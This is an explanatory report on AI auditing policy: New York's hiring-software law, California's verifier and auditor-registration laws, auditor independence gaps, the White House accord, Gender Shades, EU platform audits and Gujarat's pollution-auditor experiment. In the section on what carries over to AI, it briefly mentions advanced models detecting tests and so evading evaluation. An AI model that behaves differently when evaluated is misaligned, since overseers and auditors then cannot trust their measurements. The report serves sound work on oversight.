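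Fixed numbers work well when people agree on how to measure something. In 1967 the British Parliament set a drink-driving limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Laboratories can measure blood alcohol reliably, and its effect on drivers changes little from decade to decade, so the limit stayed in use through several generations of cars. Hiring software has no comparable measure, but a legislature can still fix how often audits take place, who must see the results and how soon the employer must publish them.

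Detailed requirements cause trouble when legislators confuse one way of causing a harm with the harm itself. The Illinois employment law bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for race or other protected characteristics. The ban is sensible, but deleting postcodes may achieve little if the software still uses other characteristics linked to race, as Amsterdam found when it left nationality out of Smart Check. The law also bans AI that has the effect of discriminating by any means, and that rule will probably last longer.

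A detailed rule can also depend on things its writers don't control. New York took its race and sex categories from a federal report that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting. DCWP can replace the categories by changing its own rule, which should be quicker than asking the council to pass a new law. This is a good reason to put details likely to change in agency rules and keep the choice of unacceptable harms in the statute.

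A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. That seems broader than New York's definition, since a factor can be substantial without outweighing all the others. But Connecticut requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts may consider an employer's testing for bias in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test. More applicants may therefore learn that software assessed them, even though the law doesn't require anyone to check whether it treated them fairly.

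### Ignorance, lobbying or weak enforcement?

New York's law failed partly because the people who wrote its requirements knew too little about auditing. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that DCWP changed the measure for scoring software from an average to a median partway through, which caused delays and extra work. Another said the rules gave so little guidance on choosing data that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results. The law also puts its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, so auditors had to press vendors that the law did not require to help. People who had done such audits could have warned the council about most of these problems, although few people had done them by 2021.

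New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it held roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates, and commenters had told it what effects the narrow definition would have. New York is therefore an imperfect test of lawmakers writing requirements alone, because they had plenty of advice and the advice conflicted.

Lobbying is a better explanation for the definition. People who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had worked to weaken the definition, and the final version was close to what industry commenters wanted. This evidence is circumstantial, and DCWP may have had its own reasons for a narrow rule, such as not wanting to require an audit of every spreadsheet that sorts applicants.

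Weak enforcement made things worse, but better enforcement could not have fixed the law as written. An inspector would have found no violation at the employer that gave its software 33% of the weight, and could not have used Local Law 144 to stop an employer from using software with a correctly published ratio of 0.5. A broader definition would also have achieved little while three-quarters of test calls were misdirected.

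The definition probably did the most damage, because it determines how many employers an inspector can act against. If so, more technical expertise would have improved the audits but not greatly increased their number.

DCWP's larger staff may soon make it clearer how much of the problem is weak enforcement and how much is the definition, as long as the definition stays the same. If inspections lead hundreds more employers to publish audits, weak enforcement was a bigger problem than it now appears. If employers mostly tell inspectors that their software counts for slightly less than the interview, and so falls outside the definition, the council will have to change it.

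## Who should write the standards, and who should check the auditors?

More advice alone would not have helped New York City's officials much with the rules on hiring software. Someone also needed to separate factual disagreements, which research can settle, from disagreements about how much unfairness applicants should have to accept.

### What each group knows

Suppose a health service wants software that examines photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and decides who needs to see a specialist. Of every 10,000 people screened, 500 do. The engineers offer three settings, with these invented results:

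| Miss rate | Patients missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2,850 |
| 5% | 25 | 1,425 |
| 10% | 50 | 760 |

Engineers know how to produce this table and whether better cameras or more training data would improve every row. But they need eye doctors to say which patients needed a specialist. The doctors also know what happens to the patients the software misses. Most will have another photograph at their next screening, but a few will lose some of their sight before then.

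Auditors know how much evidence a limit requires. If the limit is 5% and the software misses 15 of 500 patients who needed a referral, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate goes up to about 4.9%, so the software narrowly passes. To show that the same software met a 4% limit, the auditor would need about 1,500 such patients, which means screening 30,000 people. Regulators know how vendors of other products got around similar limits, and how many inspectors are available to enforce a new one.

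Patients contribute facts as well as opinions. The drops that eye clinics use can blur a patient's vision for hours, so a referral may mean losing a day's pay and finding someone to drive. Some people who are referred unnecessarily will skip their next screening. If one in ten did, about 14 people who needed a specialist would go unscreened the next year under the 2% setting, and about 7 under the 5% setting. That would shrink the stricter setting's advantage from 15 patients to about 8. Engineers and doctors could easily overlook this effect, because no test of the software would reveal it.

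Even if everyone agreed on these facts, someone would still have to choose which miss rate to accept. Lowering it from 10% to 5% finds 25 more patients and causes 665 more unnecessary referrals, or about 27 for each extra patient found. Lowering it from 5% to 2% causes 95 for each extra patient. No study can establish whether finding one more person who might go blind justifies 95 unnecessary referrals.

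Experts can make this choice without noticing, because a rule such as minimising total errors seems purely technical. Here that rule would select the 10% setting, because it counts a wasted appointment as being as bad as a missed patient. The experts should therefore publish the whole table, and somebody the public can hold to account should pick the row. The experts can still rule out a row that would not work. If the clinics can see only 2,000 people a year, the 3,340 referrals under the 2% setting would create a queue, and some patients might lose their sight while waiting.

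### Four ways to organise the work

A legislature can't go through this for every product. There are four main alternatives, some of which exist only as proposals for AI:

| | Who decides | How the rules change | How industry could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body, such as ISO | Expert committees, then a vote of national standards bodies | A review at least every five years | Large companies send staff to every meeting |
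| Audit standards board | A permanent, independent board | The board revises them as AI changes | Members come to depend on companies for information |
| Public overseer of audit firms | A non-profit body, with government approval | The body proposes and the government approves | Inspectors hope for jobs at the firms they inspect |
| State-designated verifiers | An agency picks the verifiers, who propose their own methods | The agency revises its criteria, and verifiers update their methods | Companies hire the most lenient verifier |

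The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, makes a good case for formal standards bodies in evidence quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These bodies bring together thousands of specialists in separate committees over many years. The Chamber opposed a plan for a seven-member state commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This seems right, but the main drawback of standards bodies is that they take so long, as the delays to Europe's standards show. A patients' charity probably can't afford to attend meetings for years.

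In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that any fixed standard for AI will soon be out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained the ability to handle images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began using several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers' internal audits had not tested for this because the developers had assumed that models that only produced text couldn't do it.

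Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep audit standards current and stay in regular contact with developers, auditors, governments and the public. The board would want auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as inspectors do in aviation and nuclear power. Manheim and colleagues also distinguish standards for AI, which define what a system must do, from standards for audits, which define how to check it. For the eye-screening software, one body might set the 5% limit, and another might decide how many patients an auditor must include and who may conduct the audit.

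The argument for such a board is mostly an analogy with other industries. The power to revise standards quickly would also let the board weaken them quickly, and a company would have fewer people to persuade than on a large committee. Manheim and colleagues recognise this danger of capture and cite drug regulation as a warning.

A standards board doesn't necessarily check whether auditors follow its standards. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company. The board inspects the firms that audit American public companies, and the law reserves only two of its five seats for accountants.

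Even this board had trouble with people moving between it and the firms it inspected. Former board staff who had joined KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG revised its paperwork for some of those audits, and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle charges that included this misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and their auditors. An overseer of AI auditors would need the same rule for people moving between it and the audit firms.

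### California's two laws

California has chosen state-designated verifiers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office called first-in-the-nation safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But Connecticut and Virginia already had laws on independent verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

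*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognising them and decide how it would suspend or remove one. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A verification organisation may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result.

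Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency has to identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but it doesn't have to set a standard for any particular use. One verification organisation could therefore assess the eye-screening software against a 5% limit and another against 10%, and both could keep their designation.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors is sensible because each has a reason to object to a standard that favours another, although they may all prefer a weak one. Nobody else is guaranteed a place, but the agency must consult "as appropriate" from a longer list that includes academics, unions and consumer groups. Hospitals could qualify as organisations that use AI, but the list doesn't mention doctors or patients.

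The July 2026 draft of SB 813 would have given the affected public a stronger position. It included the seven-member commission that the Chamber of Commerce opposed, with one seat for a workers' representative and another for civil society. Legislators dropped the commission before they passed the law.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates individual auditors and audit firms. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must put their registration number on their advertisements and give the client a signed report. They may not audit a company if they have an interest in it that could impair their judgement, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can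 investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. If a hospital hires a statistician to count the patients its eye-screening software misses, and no state law requires such controls, the statistician probably doesn't have to register. Registration may matter sooner for chatbots, because SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day after the two audit laws, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots.

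SB 813 doesn't require any company to have an audit. A company might want one in case it is sued, because a court must treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version instead gave companies immunity from civil claims over harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. An injured patient could then have lost the right to compensation because a lenient body had certified the AI. The final version removes most of this danger, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

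### Did California act too early?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, argues that the two laws are premature because national and international standards are still developing. It thinks California should build on those standards instead of creating its own system. TechNet, another trade association, told legislators that companies would face different rules in different states, and that similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut might be technically incompatible with California's.

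Supporters reply that waiting has drawbacks too. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the same committee that no reliable standards exist for deciding who is qualified to test advanced AI. It liked SB 813 because a standing commission could update technical requirements that would go out of date in a statute. That argument applies less well to the final law, which leaves more to the verifiers.

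The opponents' evidence helps the supporters' case. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed certification, independence and consequences for misconduct. The committee's analysis concluded from this that California lacked a framework for auditors, which the two laws are supposed to provide. Audits are also coming whether or not California is ready, because Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin a year before California's register has to open. Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", few of which exist for AI.

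The patchwork objection is more serious for companies that work in several states. California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. How much this helps will depend on which reports the agency accepts.

OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua. Its support is decent evidence that a large developer can tolerate the laws, but much weaker evidence that they will protect anyone, since OpenAI can decline an audit under SB 813.

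### Who is qualified to audit?

Licensing auditors is difficult when nobody has agreed what an AI auditor should know. The UK government has taken a slower route than California. Its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need, and leaves certifying individuals for later. This avoids locking in the wrong qualifications, but until certification starts, buyers have to judge auditors' competence themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 helps them only with auditors who certify management systems.

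Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check controls and evidence. Neither group is qualified to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, but the point fits the eye-screening example, where the team would also need an eye doctor.

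Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without all the necessary skills should subcontract or form consortia. They also propose an accreditation scheme with tiers and endorsements for specialties. For example, an auditor with an endorsement for medical imaging could sign a report on eye-screening software but would need another endorsement to sign one on hiring software.

California's AB 1405 exempts accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its rules on reporting and independence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids regulating accountants twice, since their profession already has rules on independence. But an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can tell whether an image classifier is relying on markers at the edge of an X-ray.

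### AEF-1 and its loopholes

Evaluators of advanced AI have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, bars a company from having organisational or financial control over its evaluator and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have large gaps. The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well; *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

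One of Bak-Coleman's examples is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The checklist recorded no simultaneous employment, and its question did not elicit the job discussions, but METR disclosed them in the same assessment, so readers could take them into account. California's AB 1405 would go further by barring a registered auditor from seeking or negotiating for a job with the client during a covered audit.

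But AB 1405 also has a gap. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced the first ban with the one on seeking a job during the audit, and the second with the general rule about interests that could impair an auditor's judgement. An auditor who hopes the client will hire them soon after the audit may have much the same reason to be lenient as one who already has an offer.

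AEF-1's rule against controlling an assessor also applies only to the company under evaluation. In November 2026, OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its assessors. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but even a controlling stake would not break the rule. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

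These examples show weaknesses in the rules, not that any evaluator softened a finding. A strict ban might do harm, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build them. But asking evaluators to disclose the past four years excludes nobody, and AEF-1 could adopt that rule with almost no downside.

An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with, because disclosing it doesn't remove the reason to stay on good terms with the company. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor looks promising, because it made pollution auditors' reports more accurate in an experiment in India.

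### The White House accord

The question of who counts as independent became more pressing on 29 September 2026, when six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

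Under the accord, developers monitor risks and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their controls work. Internal teams deal with the problems, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the response. Desai calls the commitment encouraging but notes that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more bluntly summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves".

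One signatory could give an experienced team six months of access to its models, staff and records. Another could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to spend two weeks reading documents about them. Both could say they had brought in an outside assessor. The board committee might notice the difference, but it would see only the problems the assessor found and was willing to report.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on assessment quality. These requirements would bring Schellman business, but they would also make it much harder to pass off the two-week review as equivalent to the six-month one. The signatories could start by stating which of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels each assessment reached and who had previously worked for whom. They wouldn't need to wait for California's criteria in 2028 or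 a White House decision.

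## Do audits change how AI is built and used?

Hiring a competent and independent assessor is worthwhile only if someone acts on the findings. Suppose an audit shows that telephone triage software often misses sepsis. Reporting the problem achieves something, and getting the vendor to fix it achieves more. But audits are meant to reduce harm, so the best measure of this one's success would be how many fewer callers with sepsis get treatment too late.

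Researchers rarely measure whether audits change how AI is built and used. They would have to estimate how much harm the software would have done without the audit, and many of the people harmed never learn that software was involved. Counting findings is easier but can mislead, because an auditor who reports 50 trivial faults looks more productive than one who reports a single lethal one. Counting fixes is better, although it misses cases like Smart Check, where Amsterdam sensibly dropped the software. New York's law on hiring software has led to few published audits, so there are few findings or fixes to count.

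### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that an audit made companies fix their AI comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Gender Shades tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, that guessed whether a face was male or female. The test used photographs of members of parliament, with similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The programs made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

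Buolamwini and Gebru sent their audit results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Computer security researchers use a similar procedure to let companies fix a flaw before it becomes public. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190 days.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the group it handled worst and the group it handled best:

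| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies improved a great deal, but the audit may not have caused all of that improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their gaps may have been shrinking too. The researchers added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the companies weren't a random sample. The named companies might also have planned some of their updates already. However, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably had some influence.

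The error rate an audit finds also depends on how the test is done. IBM tried to reproduce the audit, but counted only the answers that its program gave with more than 99% confidence. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising them, which is what police use the technology for. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that, when comparing two photographs, some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM tried to fix its data by building a more diverse collection of faces, but it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this.

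In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of the technology to police. These decisions may have prevented more harm than the technical fixes did, but they followed mass protests over racial equality, so the audit was at most one cause.

### How AI companies respond to outside evaluations

The evidence on today's general-purpose models is less encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on them.

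The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

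Companies may have fixed some of the other 86% of problems quietly, to avoid showing attackers how a safeguard works or admitting that outsiders spotted something their own staff had missed. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true share of problems fixed would be 57% instead of 14%. But a company can also announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The 14% figure is therefore best read as the share of serious findings for which the public can tell that the company did something specific.

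Governments also did little with the findings. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study recommends formal procedures for access, response and follow-up like those in other industries. Its first-listed author, Stephen Casper, has argued elsewhere for giving auditors more access. The recommendation makes sense even if the true share of fixes is much higher than 14%, because outsiders shouldn't have to guess what was fixed. Rules could require a company to reply publicly to each serious finding within, say, 90 days, and the evaluator could then repeat the test. Raji and Buolamwini did this to find out what IBM had fixed without relying on IBM's account.

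### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, and to publish both the audit report and their response to its recommendations. The audits cover the algorithms that select what users see, as well as many duties that have little to do with AI, such as publishing clear terms and conditions.

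KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Platforms with a negative overall verdict | 84% | 83% |

The overall verdicts barely changed because failing one duty is usually enough to make the overall verdict negative. The duty platforms failed most often in 2025 was telling users promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative verdict on this. Negative verdicts on recommendation algorithms disappeared, although KPMG says platforms still didn't explain well enough how they weight the factors behind a recommendation.

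The fall in negative verdicts from 11% to 6% may show that platforms are improving, but it could also reflect the four new platforms in the second round. The percentages also leave out duties on which an auditor gave no verdict, so the negative share falls whenever an auditor withholds a verdict that would have been negative. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it benefits if the audits seem to work.

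X, formerly Twitter, shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of DSA audits and found that only X received a negative verdict on any of the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, such as risks to public health or civic debate. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising affected such risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, saying that the European Commission was still investigating and might disagree with them.

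X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to an industry group that often advises auditors to withhold a verdict on any duty the Commission is investigating. BDO did so, and the negative verdicts on those duties disappeared. Auditors say, reasonably, that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen, but the policy leaves platforms without an independent verdict on the duties that regulators worry about most.

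Auditors also reached different overall verdicts in similar circumstances. In 2025, X got a negative overall verdict because of the number of Commission investigations, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall verdict. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative verdicts on individual duties in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative verdicts in 2025, even though its auditor was the same. It seems unlikely that Wikipedia's compliance worsened that much in a year.

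Part of the problem is that the law gives no benchmark for a good risk assessment. According to Albert, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. Platforms must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, for example, and at least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment. Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 reports and found significant problems even in how auditors verified platforms' transparency, which ought to be easier to check.

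There is little sign that regulators have relied on the audits. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X for breaching transparency rules. The Commission opened the X case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can't have prompted it, though they might have supplied useful background.

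### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of this evidence can show cause and effect, because nobody assigned the audits at random. The best experiment on auditing concerns factories. Highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

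The sample was 473 plants around two cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning.
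- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system. These are the results there for particles in boiler smoke:

| Readings under the old system | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

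The auditors were evidently making up readings that met the limit but still looked plausible. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest auditors.

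Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

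The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a harsh penalty.

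The experiment compared a good audit system with a bad one, so it doesn't show that audits are better than no audits. It also tested the four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

### What carries over to AI

Most AI audits have the same weakness as Gujarat's old system because the audited companies choose and pay their own auditors, as employers do in New York and platforms do in Europe. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public reports that developers released with their models. The developers did 68% of these evaluations internally and funded some of the outside evaluators they used.

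New York could copy the Gujarat system almost exactly. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have a second auditor recalculate one in five impact ratios from the original records. Two honest auditors with the same records should get the same ratio. The city could also test the new system by using it for only half of employers at first. But employers would have less reason than Gujarat's factories to change their behaviour, because Local Law 144 doesn't penalise a bad ratio.

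Gujarat's system would be harder to copy for general-purpose models. Its engineers could take the same measurements in the same places with the same equipment. Two teams looking for dangerous abilities in a language model might use different tests and reach different conclusions, even if both did good work. A bonus for accuracy would be risky, because auditors could earn it by running whatever tests they expected the second team to run. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on rewards that depend on an evaluator's findings might also rule out such a bonus, unless the forum made an exception for accuracy.

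Surprise visits would also work less well for AI than for factories. Factory managers can't clean up for engineers they aren't expecting, but advanced models can increasingly detect tests, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Auditors could partly get around this by examining records of real use.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. An auditor may need months to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, which seems sensible for audits of AI developers too.

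Paying auditors centrally and rechecking a sample of their work should transfer most easily to AI, because neither requires agreement on what a safe model is. A second team could at least confirm that the first team ran the tests it reported and got the results it published.

### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Some critics think weak audits do harm by making people trust systems they should be checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

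As an invented example, suppose 1% of a hospital's patient summaries contain a serious error, and doctors who distrust the software catch 80% of those errors. Then 0.2% of summaries have a serious error that goes uncaught. If the software passes a superficial audit and the doctors relax, they might catch only 40%, which would triple that share to 0.6% even though the software hasn't changed. The audit would have had to cut the software's errors by two-thirds to make up for the doctors' relaxation.

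A clean result can easily reassure readers more than the test justifies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testing a model's abilities sets only a lower bound on what it can do, because people may get more out of the model in real use than the testers did. A model that fails to help testers with a cyberattack might still help a more skilful attacker.

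*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies even though experts can't agree on how dangerous the technology is. This is a good objection to voluntary testing, but a weaker one for products that need approval before sale, such as medical devices, because their manufacturers already have to supply the evidence.

Gujarat only partly supports these critics. The old audits were mostly worthless, but the regulator knew this and gave them only a cursory review, so they wasted money without misleading the people who enforced the law. They may have misled people living near the factories. Hospitals and job applicants are probably more like those residents than like the regulator, since they can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one.

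Weak audits can also be useful by leaving a public record. The law made X publish both auditors' reports, which is the only reason outsiders know that it replaced a critical auditor with a more cautious one. Without any audit, buyers might believe the vendor, which would be no safer. A weak audit is most likely to do harm when the public sees only a certificate, or when passing protects a company from lawsuits, as it would have under the first version of California's SB 813.

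How often AI audits create false confidence is an open question that a hospital could help answer cheaply. It could give two randomly chosen groups of doctors the same summaries of fictional patients, with planted errors, and tell only one group that the software that wrote them had passed an audit. If that group caught noticeably fewer errors, the hospital would know how much more accurate audited software had to be to make up for the extra errors doctors missed.
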